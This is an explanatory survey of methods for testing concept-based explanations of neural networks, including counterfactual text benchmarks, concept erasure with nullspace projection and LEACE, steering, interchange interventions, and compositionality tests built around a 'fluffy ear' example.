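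Failing this test is good evidence that an explanation is unreliable, because the explanation still includes something that is no longer in the picture. Passing is much weaker evidence of reliability because, as Ding and colleagues point out, it means only that their edits revealed no inconsistency. The cited concept may not have produced the answer inside the model.

### Texts with known counterfactuals

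Text-model researchers have gone further in using counterfactuals to grade explanation methods. For *CEBaB* (2022), crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping the rest the same. For example, they might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but leave the comments about the decor and the rude waiter alone. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Comparing a model's outputs on the original and rewritten reviews shows the effect of the change, and a good explanation method should predict that effect without seeing the rewritten review.

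Most methods did badly, including TCAV, and a simple baseline beat nearly all of them. The baseline looks for another review that appears to have the desired combination of aspects, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews.

The rewritten reviews are an imperfect standard, because they show how people edit a text when asked to change one thing. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace the crowdworkers with an explicit causal model. They write equations for how concepts affect one another in job applications, medical self-reports and interviews with nurses, and have a language model turn each set of values into a text. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it, and generate the text again with the same fictional author and template and no randomness. For example, changing an applicant's gender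 may also change their education.

Of eight explanation methods tested on five text models, the best was a form of matching, which looks for a similar text and here measures similarity with a network trained on the same task. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it put pairs of effects in the right order about 74 per cent of the time. Asking a language model to rewrite the text gave an error of 0.55, although rewriting had beaten matching on CEBaB.

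Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit texts much as people do. The new benchmark may favour matching for a similar reason, since the matched texts come from the same generator as the correct answers. The reversal suggests that a method's rank depends heavily on how the counterfactuals were made, which is a reason for caution about image edits too.

### Why "fluffy ear" can't change alone

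A writer can edit a restaurant review to make the food worse while keeping the service the same. A composite concept such as "fluffy ear" doesn't allow this kind of edit, because removing or shaving the ear also removes the fluffy ear.

Philosophers of causation call an intervention that changes several variables at once "fat-handed". Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, define a fat-handed intervention as one that influences its final effect along two or more causal paths. The machine-learning paper *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) uses the term for any intervention with more than one target.

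If an editor mistakenly adds grey hair when it ages a face, a better editor could fix the problem, but no editor can fix it for the fluffy ear. Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss the same difficulty for wholes and their parts, using the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of certain cells releasing potassium, losing pressure and collapsing. Nobody can make the leaf fold without changing something in the cells, although a small change in the cells may leave the leaf as it was. Most philosophers who work on such cases deny that these events cause the folding, because the events and the folding overlap in space and happen at the same time.

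In the photograph, the ear and its fluff make up the fluffy ear, so it would be a mistake to look for a causal effect between them. In the network, however, "fluffy", "ear" and "fluffy ear" can be separate quantities, and one can causally affect another.

"Remove the fluffy ear" is also an ambiguous instruction. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses a similar problem with total cholesterol, which combines one kind that protects against heart disease and another that promotes it. The effect of changing the total therefore depends on which kind changes. Likewise, cutting off the ear and shaving it both remove the fluffy ear, but they could have quite different effects on a classifier, and an average of those effects would describe neither.

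### Four pictures of one animal

An editor can get around part of the problem by moving the fluff from the ears to the tail, although nobody can remove "fluffy ear" while keeping the fluff and the ear in the same place. This takes four pictures of one cat, with its ears visible in all of them, covering every combination of smooth or fluffy ears and a smooth or fluffy tail.

The outputs below are invented scores that two classifiers might give for some breed of cat. One model responds to fluff anywhere on the animal, and the other only to fluffy ears.

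| Picture | Uses "fluffy" anywhere | Uses "fluffy ear" |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth ears, smooth tail | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fluffy tail only | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fluffy ears only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both fluffy | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Comparing only the smooth cat and the fluffy-eared cat would give an effect of 0.6 for both models. The picture with the fluffy tail distinguishes the models because it contains an ear and something fluffy but no fluffy ear.

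The interaction measures whether the effect of fluff on the ears depends on the tail:

interaction = f(both) − f(ears only) − f(tail only) + f(neither)

For the model that uses fluff anywhere, the interaction is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, because fluffy ears raise its score by 0.6 when the tail is smooth and have no effect when the tail is already fluffy. For the model that uses fluffy ears, the interaction is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.

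The composite concept "fluffy ear" produces no interaction here. The cat has ears in every picture, so the concept depends only on whether those ears are fluffy, and the tail is irrelevant. But an interaction of zero isn't enough to identify the composite, because a model that adds up all the fluff might give 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which also has an interaction of zero. The effect of the tail on its own distinguishes this model, since fluff on the tail raises its score by 0.3.

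The formula should use logits where they are available. Suppose a model's logit is −2 for the smooth cat and rises by 3 each for fluffy ears and a fluffy tail. The logits are then −2, 1, 1 and 4, and their interaction is zero. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.12, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.98, and their interaction is −0.36 only because a probability can't exceed 1.

Four pictures do not rule out some alternatives. A model that needs an ear and some fluff, but ignores where the fluff is, would give the same outputs as a model that uses fluff anywhere. Removing the ears from the cat with the fluffy tail would distinguish the two, because only the first model's score would fall. A model that responds to fluff near the top of the picture, or anywhere on the head, would give the same outputs as one that uses fluffy ears. Changing the cat's pose would test the first possibility, and adding a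 picture with fluffy cheeks and smooth ears would test the second. The editor should also add about the same area of fluff to the ears and the tail, since a tail has much more room for it.

Even a perfect set of pictures can't show whether the network builds "fluffy ear" from its component concepts or detects it separately. Either kind of network could give 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, because shaving the ear changes the pixels that both take as input. Telling them apart requires editing the activations.

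## What does changing a concept inside the network show?

Researchers can edit a layer's activations to remove "fluffy", add more of it, or copy its value from another picture. They then run the remaining layers and compare the output with the output for the same picture without the edit.

If the output changes, the edit caused the change, because nothing else differed between the two runs. It is much harder to show that the edit changed only fluffiness, and that it changed all of it.

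### Removing a concept

One way to remove a concept is to flatten the activations x along the direction that a probe uses. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

x′ = x − (w · x)w

The probe's score w · x′ is now zero for every picture, but a new probe trained on the edited activations can often find the concept along another direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the step until no linear probe does better than guessing. They call this iterative nullspace projection, since a probe's nullspace is the set of vectors it scores as zero.

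They tested it on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. A linear classifier perfectly separated words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds of projection, its accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that a single step is enough. Their theorem says that the activations are useless to a linear probe exactly when every group has the same mean. A linear score's average over the fluffy pictures is just the score of their average activations. If the fluffy and non-fluffy pictures have the same average, no linear score can differ between them on average. The smallest edit that achieves this is

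x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the activations. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that is correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept that is either present or absent, this removes at most one direction. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that when the activations already have mean zero and vary equally in all directions, the formula reduces to removing the component along the difference of means. Six months before LEACE, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had also found that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and disturbed the other words less.

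### Adding a concept, or copying it from another picture

Steering adds a multiple of a concept vector v to the activations:

x′ = x + αv

The researcher chooses the strength α, and a negative α subtracts the concept. Unlike erasure, steering makes the same change inside the network for every picture, whether or not the picture shows the concept.

An interchange intervention takes the value from another picture. Suppose picture A shows a fluffy cat and picture B a smooth one. For a direction v of length 1, the edited activations for B are

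x′_B = x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B)v

B now has A's value along v and is otherwise unchanged. The advantage of copying is that the network produced the value itself, whereas a researcher can set α to anything.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses interventions of this kind to explain what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. One writes the algorithm as a causal diagram and assigns a part of the network to each variable. The diagram might, for instance, have arrows from "fluffy" and "ear" to "fluffy ear", and from there to the answer. If the network carries out the algorithm, swapping a variable's value in the diagram should have the same effect on the output as swapping the matching part of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual score, interchange-intervention accuracy, which measures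 how well the two outputs agree.

The right part of the network may be a direction spread over hundreds of units, so researchers use a computer to search for it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which adjusts the directions step by step until swapping values along them changes the output as the diagram predicts. Researchers originally had to choose the number of directions by hand, but the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form, in which a reversible map turns the activations into separate blocks of numbers, one for each variable and one for everything else.

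The original search found perfect matches for two relations, whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". Closer inspection showed that the part of the network that seemed to represent entailment consisted of separate representations of the words' identities. The part for equality could not be broken down in this way. A part of a network can therefore pass the test for a composite concept even if it only represents simpler concepts separately, which is a reason to check whether any "fluffy ear" direction that a search finds can be broken down too.

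### The concept may still be there

After Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from their word vectors, a small nonlinear network could still recover it with 85.0 per cent accuracy. They expected this, because their method only protects against linear classifiers. The later layers of an image classifier are also nonlinear, so if the classifier still answers "cat" after "fluffy" is erased, it may still be using fluffiness in a form that the erasure missed.

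For example, suppose smooth animals have the value 0 along some direction, while half of the fluffy ones have +1 and half have −1. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe cannot tell them apart, but squaring the value separates them perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

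A correlated concept causes further trouble. In the earlier example with 1,000 pictures, "fluffy" and "ear" agree in 950, and each adds its own perpendicular vector to the activations. Ignoring random variation, erasing "fluffy" with LEACE gives these values along the two vectors:

| Picture | Number | Along "fluffy", before and after | Along "ear", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluffy, ear | 475 | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.55 |
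| Fluffy, no ear | 25 | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → −0.45 |
| Not fluffy, ear | 25 | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 1.45 |
| Not fluffy, no ear | 475 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.45 |

The value along "fluffy" is now the same everywhere, and the average along "ear" is 0.5 for fluffy and non-fluffy pictures alike, so a newly trained linear probe for "fluffy" would learn nothing. Yet among the pictures with an ear, the fluffy ones have a value of 0.55 along "ear" and the others 1.45, so a later layer can still use the difference between a fluffy ear and a smooth one.

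Ravfogel and colleagues describe the same problem with professions. Gender may be unreadable across a whole set of people but readable among the nurses, so in some experiments they trained each probe on one profession at a time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise contrasts erasing a concept across a whole dataset with erasing it within each class. It also points out that a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal. In the table, labelling a picture fluffy whenever its "ear" value is above 0.5 would be right 95 per cent of the time. The theorem covers the losses that people use to train probes, but not this kind of cut-off.

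The erasure has also damaged "ear". The gap between the common pictures with an ear and those without has shrunk from 1 to 0.1, so a network that relies only on ears could fail after the erasure and appear to rely on fluffiness. Balancing the pictures, with 250 in each row, prevents these problems because the same formula then sets the value along "fluffy" to 0.5 and leaves "ear" unchanged. To check an erasure, it therefore helps to test whether new probes can still find "fluffy" among the pictures with ears, as well as in the whole set.

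A concept may also survive as a second copy. In a vision transformer, erasing "fluffy" from the token for the whole picture leaves it in the tokens for the patches, where later layers can still use it. In language models, researchers have found backup components that are normally inactive but take over when another component fails. Belrose and colleagues address copies by erasing the concept at every layer in turn, fitting each erasure to the activations as changed by earlier erasures.

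### The edit may damage other concepts

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that probe-based removal can be badly misleading. They prove that a probe may put weight on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features separate the examples perfectly. This happens because common training methods favour the direction that leaves the widest gap between examples with and without the concept, and giving the correlated feature a little weight can widen that gap.

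Suppose the first number in the activations stands for "ear" and the second for "fluffy". A classifier answers "ear" whenever the first number is positive, and doesn't use the second. The probe for "fluffy" should point along (0, 1) but points partly towards "ear", along (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction moves a fluffy animal from (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24) and a smooth one from (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2). Both animals have ears, but the classifier now answers "ear" only for the smooth one, so an edit meant to remove fluffiness has made the classifier's answer depend on it.

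Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers they had trained on examples with only one value of the concept, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One classifier detected number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to remove was sentence length. Nullspace projection should have made no difference, but after enough rounds the classifier's accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. It fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In one case where the two labels agreed in 80 per cent of examples, accuracy began to drop at round 27, and by then changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points.

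The same thing happened with real text. When the researchers removed the concept of negation from a classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, its accuracy fell to chance, except when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated. These classifiers did not rely on the removed concept, so the drop in accuracy was not evidence that they used it. The experiments tested nullspace projection and a method that trains a network to defeat a probe, but not LEACE. LEACE makes a smaller edit, though the table shows it can still damage a correlated concept.

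The size of the edit can also change the conclusion about where a model uses a concept. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment that removed parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from one layer of the language model BERT at a time. Nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions without completely hiding the concept, and the effect on the model was greatest at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, and the effect was greatest at layer 11.

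### Activations the network never produces

Erasing parts of speech at every layer makes larger language models much worse at predicting text. Belrose and colleagues measured how many bits per byte of text a model needs to predict what comes next, where fewer is better. Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, normally needs 0.62. It needed 3.20 after they erased parts of speech with LEACE, 4.69 after they used an older erasure method, and 0.63 after they removed the same number of random directions. They take this as strong evidence that the models rely on parts of speech, and add that the older method alone would have overestimated the effect.

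LEACE may overestimate it as well. Guessing each token from its overall frequency takes only 2.66 bits per byte and requires no knowledge of grammar, so a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do at least that well. Pythia 12B did worse, which suggests that the edited activations were so unusual that the later layers could not process them properly. The LLaMA models did better, at 1.73 to 1.96 bits per byte, compared with 2.90 for guessing by frequency. The random erasure is also a weak control. It shows that losing a few directions is generally harmless, but random directions may carry little information that the model needs.

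An interchange intervention copies a real value, but the resulting combination of activations can still be new. If a network was trained only on pictures in which fluffy animals have visible ears, copying the "fluffy" value from a cat into the activations for an earless animal produces a combination that no picture has produced before.

### A route the network doesn't normally use

Interchange interventions can mislead in a less obvious way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate it with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. For an input x, the hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

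y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. The third carries the input to the output.

Suppose we take the direction halfway between the first two units, and swap the value along it from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 3. The hidden units change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. A researcher would expect this output if the direction carried the input, but the third unit, which does carry it, hasn't changed. The swap activated the second unit because the first unit's value differs between the two inputs.

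Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the language model GPT-2 Small. In their task, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model passes along the position of the repeated name, and had found that one block of units in layer 8 contributes little. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in this block that seemed to carry the position. The table shows how far each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's scores. At 100 per cent the lead is gone, and above that the wrong name scores higher on average.

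| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% |
| A direction in the main stream | 140.7% |
| That direction without the corresponding part | 127.5% |

The main stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. The direction found there works almost as well when the researchers remove the part that the next weights ignore. The direction in the block fails this test. Swapping it intact also has a large effect, even though swapping the whole block has almost none and slightly strengthens the right answer.

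Makelov and colleagues accept that, mathematically, the block could represent the position twice, in two directions whose effects cancel out. They consider this unlikely, because a direction of this kind probably exists in every such block that lies between two communicating parts of a model. They also admit that in the three-unit network the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" depend on the choice of axes, and that rotating the axes can make the misleading direction look like the real one. In GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components, so the distinction is less arbitrary.

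This illusion mainly affects directions chosen by searching for an effect on the output. A difference of means contains only directions in which the two groups differ, so it has no dormant part to activate. Its weakness is that it also picks up correlated concepts. If both methods find similar directions for "fluffy", that is better evidence than either method gives alone.

### Can any algorithm be found in any network?

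Distributed alignment search usually looks for straight directions, but the definition of a match between a network and an algorithm doesn't require them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the search isn't restricted to straight directions, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same answers. The assumptions include that a layer's activations differ for every input and that they can produce every output.

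The fluffy ear example shows why. If every picture produces different activations, a flexible enough map can identify the picture from its activations and encode in separate places whether it shows something fluffy and whether it shows an ear. Swapping "fluffy" then works perfectly, because the map itself carries out the algorithm. This would happen both with a network that builds "fluffy ear" from "fluffy" and "ear" and with one that detects all three separately, so we couldn't use a perfect score to tell the two networks apart.

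The experiments support this. With a nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task in untrained language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that can't do the task. On a different task, about whether pairs of things are equal, random networks reached more than 80 per cent.

Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed. But that restriction assumes that the network stores its concepts linearly, and they cite growing evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. A linear search would miss "fluffy" if it were one of them. Linear maps can also mislead, as the direction in GPT-2 shows. Sutter and colleagues also cite work showing that several algorithms can match the same network.

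Geiger and colleagues place the problem in an older debate. Early accounts in philosophy held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links the states of the two. Critics argued that this condition was far too easy to satisfy, and many philosophers concluded that the mappings must be restricted. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose restrictions allow too many claims about what a system represents, and they suggest exploring the question through generalisation and prediction. For example, a map fitted to cats should also predict the effect of swaps on rabbits if it captures how the network handles fluffy ears, but there is no reason to expect this if it has only memorised the cats.

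Another partial answer comes from Sutter and colleagues' finding that, as a language model learns, simpler maps are enough for a perfect match. A researcher could therefore fit equally complex maps to a trained network and a random one, and count only the difference in accuracy as evidence. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much, but this comparison would at least show when a map's accuracy doesn't depend on what the network learned.

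### Which sets of concepts are enough?

Erasing one concept at a time can miss concepts that can substitute for each other. If either whiskers or fluff is enough for the model to answer "cat", erasing only one of them doesn't change the answer, so both look irrelevant. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that erases sets of concepts instead.

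They look for sufficient sets and necessary sets of concepts. A set is sufficient if the answer stays the same as long as the network keeps those concepts, whichever others they erase. It is necessary if erasing those concepts and keeping the rest changes the answer. They look for minimal sets of both kinds, from which no concept can be dropped. For the cat, {whiskers, fluff} would be a minimal necessary set, although neither concept is necessary alone. In one of their examples, {forest} was sufficient for a network to label a picture "deer".

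Checking these definitions directly is infeasible, because with 300 concepts, testing whether two are sufficient would mean trying 2²⁹⁸ combinations of the rest. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the network is monotonic, meaning that if it still gives its original answer after some concepts are erased, restoring any of them never changes that answer. Under this assumption, they can test the two concepts by erasing all the others at once and running the network once.

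They tested the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one by one, to sets they had found sufficient. Depending on the network and the class, the answer stayed the same in between 52.5 and 99.1 per cent of checks. They argue that this supports the assumption in a probabilistic sense. That is fair for the best cases, but not for the worst. When a network mistook rivers for crops in satellite pictures, restoring concepts to a "sufficient" set changed the answer almost half the time. The minimal necessary sets don't need the assumption, because if erasing only part of a set changed the answer, the search would find that smaller set instead.

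The concept vectors come from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Canizales and colleagues average CLIP's vectors for several captions about a concept, and use linear maps to translate between CLIP and the network under study. They compare three ways to erase a concept. LEACE is one, and the second, SpLiCE, rewrites the activations z as a sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the erased ones. The third is their own:

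r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t)

The columns of C are the concept vectors, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of CᵀC. t lists the desired strength of each concept, which is zero for the erased concepts and unchanged for the others. The formula gives the smallest edit that achieves these strengths.

The results depend heavily on the method. For photographs that one network correctly labelled "car", the same search procedure found an average of about 1,602 minimal necessary sets per picture with the researchers' own method, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SpLiCE. Some of the difference is due to time limits, because LEACE is slow, and the search found no sufficient sets for these photographs with LEACE. SpLiCE has the more basic flaw that it can change the activations even when there is nothing to erase. In one type of network, this changed the answer so often that the researchers stopped using SpLiCE there.

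Their method fits their definition of erasure, but a strength of zero along one vector doesn't mean the concept is gone. The method also works badly when concepts are correlated. If the vectors for "fluffy" and "ear" have a cosine of 0.99, removing "fluffy" while holding "ear" fixed takes an edit about seven times as large as removing "fluffy" alone. An edit of that size could easily change the answer for reasons unrelated to fluffiness.

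Some findings are more reassuring. For the four groups of pictures they report in most detail, at most five sets explained every picture under at least one erasure method, and the most common sets were mostly stable between two halves of a group. But a mistake that the method makes every time would also be stable. One of the most common sets for pictures of ships was "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Canizales and colleagues treat such sets as signs that the network relies on irrelevant concepts, but a poor "sausage" vector would produce the same result.

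### Steering what a model says it sees

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) apply steering to six models that give written answers to questions about pictures. To get a vector for "cat", they take 100 pairs of pictures, one with a cat and one with the cat edited out, and average the differences in activations. They add the vector at one layer while the model describes another picture, and a language model judges whether the description now contains the concept.

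At the best layer, steering succeeded on average in 75 per cent of attempts with emotions, 59 per cent with objects, 26 per cent with visual styles and 25 per cent with abstract concepts such as justice. Objects responded at only a few layers, while abstract concepts responded more evenly across the network. Deng and colleagues infer that the models store objects locally and spread abstract concepts across many layers. The results fit that, but a weak effect at many layers could also mean that the vector for "justice" is poor, since each pair of photographs used to build it matches an image of justice with an unrelated image of injustice.

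Steering can fail when it is too strong. At five times the normal strength, the vectors still worked well in the middle layers, but the success rate collapsed in the last ones, where Deng and colleagues think the model may get stuck repeating itself or producing nonsense. Steering may also change what a model describes without changing how it reasons. A vector for the extra lines that people draw to solve geometry problems made words like "parallel" more likely, but not words like "connect", and the best model's accuracy rose by only 1.6 per cent.

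They also subtracted the vectors. The models then mentioned the object much less often, but the logit for its name rose by about 14 to 18. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model overcompensates by paying more attention to the object in the picture, but acknowledge that they inferred this from behaviour. They measured only the logit of the object's name, so a simpler possibility is that the edit raised the logits of all words by the same amount, which would make the name no more likely than before.

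To check that a vector represents the concept, they compute a faithfulness ratio:

ρ = effect of adding the vector to pictures without the concept / effect of the concept itself

Both effects are changes in the logit for the concept's name. The denominator is the difference in that logit between the pictures that show the concept and their edited copies. A ratio of 1 means that adding the "cat" vector raises the logit for "cat" as much as a real cat does. The ratios ranged from 0.78 for abstract concepts in one model to 0.98 for objects in another. Deng and colleagues take these ratios as strong evidence that the vectors are genuine representations.

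The ratio shows that the vectors have about the right strength. But the swap in the three-unit network would score exactly 1, because it changes the output from 3 to 5 just as changing the input does, though through a route that the network never uses. This problem is less likely to affect Deng and colleagues' vectors, which are differences of means in the main stream. A greater risk is that a vector represents something broader than its name. A vector named "cat" could actually represent "animal" and still raise the logit for "cat" as much as a cat does, which would give the same ratio. Measuring how much the vector also raises the logits for "dog" and "rabbit" would show whether it is specific to cats.

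## If a constituent concept is removed, does the composite concept fail?

A network that builds "fluffy ear" from "fluffy" and "ear" should stop recognising fluffy ears when someone erases "fluffy". The philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts predicts something similar for minds. In Lovering and Pavlick's summary of his 1998 version, concepts are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and a composite inherits its content from its constituents. Concepts also act as causes and effects in the mind and apply to things in the world. People learn many of their concepts, and two people can have the same one.

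On this theory, nobody can think of a fluffy ear without also thinking "fluffy" and "ear", and the thought has its effects through them. Someone who likes to stroke fluffy things reaches for the ear because "fluffy" is part of the thought. If we could delete "fluffy" from her mind, she would be left with the thought of an ear.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, doubted that neural networks could offer a rival account of thinking. They observed that mental abilities come in related groups, so anyone who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. A mind that assembles thoughts from parts, as we assemble sentences from words, would have this property automatically. They argued that a network either can't explain the property or explains it only by implementing a system of symbols that combine in this way. According to *Fodor and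 Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), they thought that the internal states of an implementing network would be irrelevant to psychology. But anyone explaining an image classifier needs to understand those internal states, and Lovering and Pavlick note that Fodor and Pylyshyn never said how to tell whether a network has implemented such a system.

### Can a constituent act without being there?

The word "fluffy" is part of the phrase "fluffy ear", but activations are lists of numbers and needn't have parts of this kind. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed how such a list can still encode a structure. Each property gets a vector, and so does each role in which something can have that property. To bind a property to a role, we multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other. We then add together the resulting arrays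 for all the property-role pairs.

Take the cat with fluffy ears and a smooth tail, and choose these vectors:

fluffy = (1, 1), smooth = (1, −1), ear = (1, 2), tail = (2, −1)

"Fluffy ear" becomes (1, 2, 1, 2) and "smooth tail" becomes (2, −1, −2, 1), so the whole cat is (3, 1, −1, 3). The cat with smooth ears and a fluffy tail is (3, 1, 1, −3). The two cats therefore have different codes, although both have the same four ingredients. We can also find out what the first cat's ears are like by multiplying each half of its list by the "ear" vector and adding up, which gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 and −1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 5. The result, (5, 5), is five times "fluffy". For the other cat we get (5, −5), which is five times "smooth".

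So we can recover the constituents exactly, but (1, 2, 1, 2) doesn't appear anywhere in (3, 1, −1, 3). Fodor and McLaughlin attacked this feature in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990). They count something as a classical constituent only if it is present whenever the whole is present. As Aydede explains in *Language of Thought* (1997), their main worry was that a constituent that isn't present can't cause anything.

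Smolensky compared his vectors to the sound of a chord, in which the notes merge into one wave but a listener can still pick them out. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, replies that the notes in a chord really are there, because sound waves pass through each other unchanged. A network, however, could produce (3, 1, −1, 3) without ever having produced the constituent (1, 2, 1, 2). Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, argues that tensor products do have constituents in the classical sense.

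In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) trained a network to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" into 13 numbers. He then trained a second network to turn the code for a sentence directly into the code for its passive form, "Michael is loved by John". The second network learned from 75 pairs of sentences and got all 50 of the remaining pairs right, without extracting the individual words. The grammar was tiny and the training covered more than half of all the possible sentences, but the result shows that processing can be sensitive to constituents that are only implicit. Aydede considers it an open empirical question how far this goes, and complains that Fodor and McLaughlin treat their answer as obvious.

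If a cause is something we can change to alter an outcome, the dispute matters less for the fluffy ear. We can subtract "fluffy ear" from (3, 1, −1, 3) and add "smooth ear", which is (1, 2, −1, −2). Looking up the ears in the new code, (3, 1, −3, −1), gives "smooth", and looking up the tail gives the same answer as before. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, accepts that such components aren't present as parts, but notes that a network can be wired to answer questions about them. In such a network, changing the constituent changes the answer, whether or not the constituent is a separate part.

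### Daxes and blicks

Lovering and Pavlick tested whether trained image models meet several of Fodor's conditions. They drew pictures of 18 invented classes, each combining one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two strokes (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for instance, has ovals in a horizontal layout with clean strokes. They made 1,000 training pictures of each class, so the constituents weren't correlated the way "fluffy" and "ear" are in photographs.

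The task is harder for people than it sounds. The researchers showed 150 people three examples of each class and asked them to classify new pictures. The majority answer was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. People often could not tell whether an edge was clean or fuzzy.

The study used five encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Three were pretrained, one on the labelled photographs of ImageNet and two, with different designs, as part of CLIP. The researchers left these three unchanged and trained the other two from scratch on the invented classes. For every encoder, they trained a linear classifier to name the class from the encoder's output, and linear probes to detect the constituents. To erase a constituent, they used nullspace projection, which removes the directions that a probe relies on. The results apply to these models,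 which all date from 2022 or earlier.

One test checked whether the models name classes by the right visible features. The researchers drew sets of pictures that shared the positions and sizes of the shapes but differed in layout, shape or stroke, and the models named about 98 per cent of them correctly. The researchers then gave each class its own colour in most or all of its training pictures and tested the models on pictures where colour no longer matched class. When 99 per cent of a class's training pictures had its colour, the pretrained models still got about 75 per cent right. When all of them did, they still went by shape about half the time. This is good evidence that the models respond to the right features, but a model that stored 18 complete templates could also pass.

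Another test examined whether a constituent is represented the same way wherever it occurs. The researchers trained a layout probe on three classes that differed only in layout, then tested it on classes with other shapes and strokes. Probes trained this way were right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing a layout or a shape and 50 per cent for guessing a stroke. Probes trained on 15 of the 18 classes did better when tested on the remaining three. The representation of "vertical" is therefore at least partly the same for ovals as for rectangles.

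The modularity test was to erase one kind of constituent, such as layout, and check the probes again. If a model is modular, the layout probes should then fail, while the probes for shape and stroke should keep working. The models largely passed, but when the probes and the erasure were learned from only three classes, erasing layout sometimes also made shape harder to detect.

### The test that every model failed

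The last test is the one relevant to the fluffy ear. The researchers erased the layout and had the classifier name the class. If the classifier depends on the layout that the probe found, its accuracy for layout should drop to chance. It should confuse a dax with a slup, which differs only in layout, but still distinguish a dax from a blick, which has a different shape.

The classifier's accuracy stayed far above chance in all five models, whether or not the classes had been used to fit the erasure. More rounds of projection made the classifier worse at everything, including the constituents the researchers were trying to keep. Lovering and Pavlick count this as a failure too, since a network that had lost only the layout should still be able to identify the shape.

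They infer that the classifier relies on a different part of the representation from the one the probes use. They are cautious about what this implies because the test covers a whole system, including the erasure tool, and that tool may cause a model's failure.

The three pretrained encoders had never been trained on daxes, so they had not learned "dax" as a composite concept. The researchers' linear classifier put it together from the encoder's output. In these models, the test shows whether the classifier and the probe, both linear and both applied to that output, rely on the same directions. It is little evidence of how the network builds one concept from another. The two encoders trained from scratch are better evidence because they had learned the classes themselves, and they failed as well.

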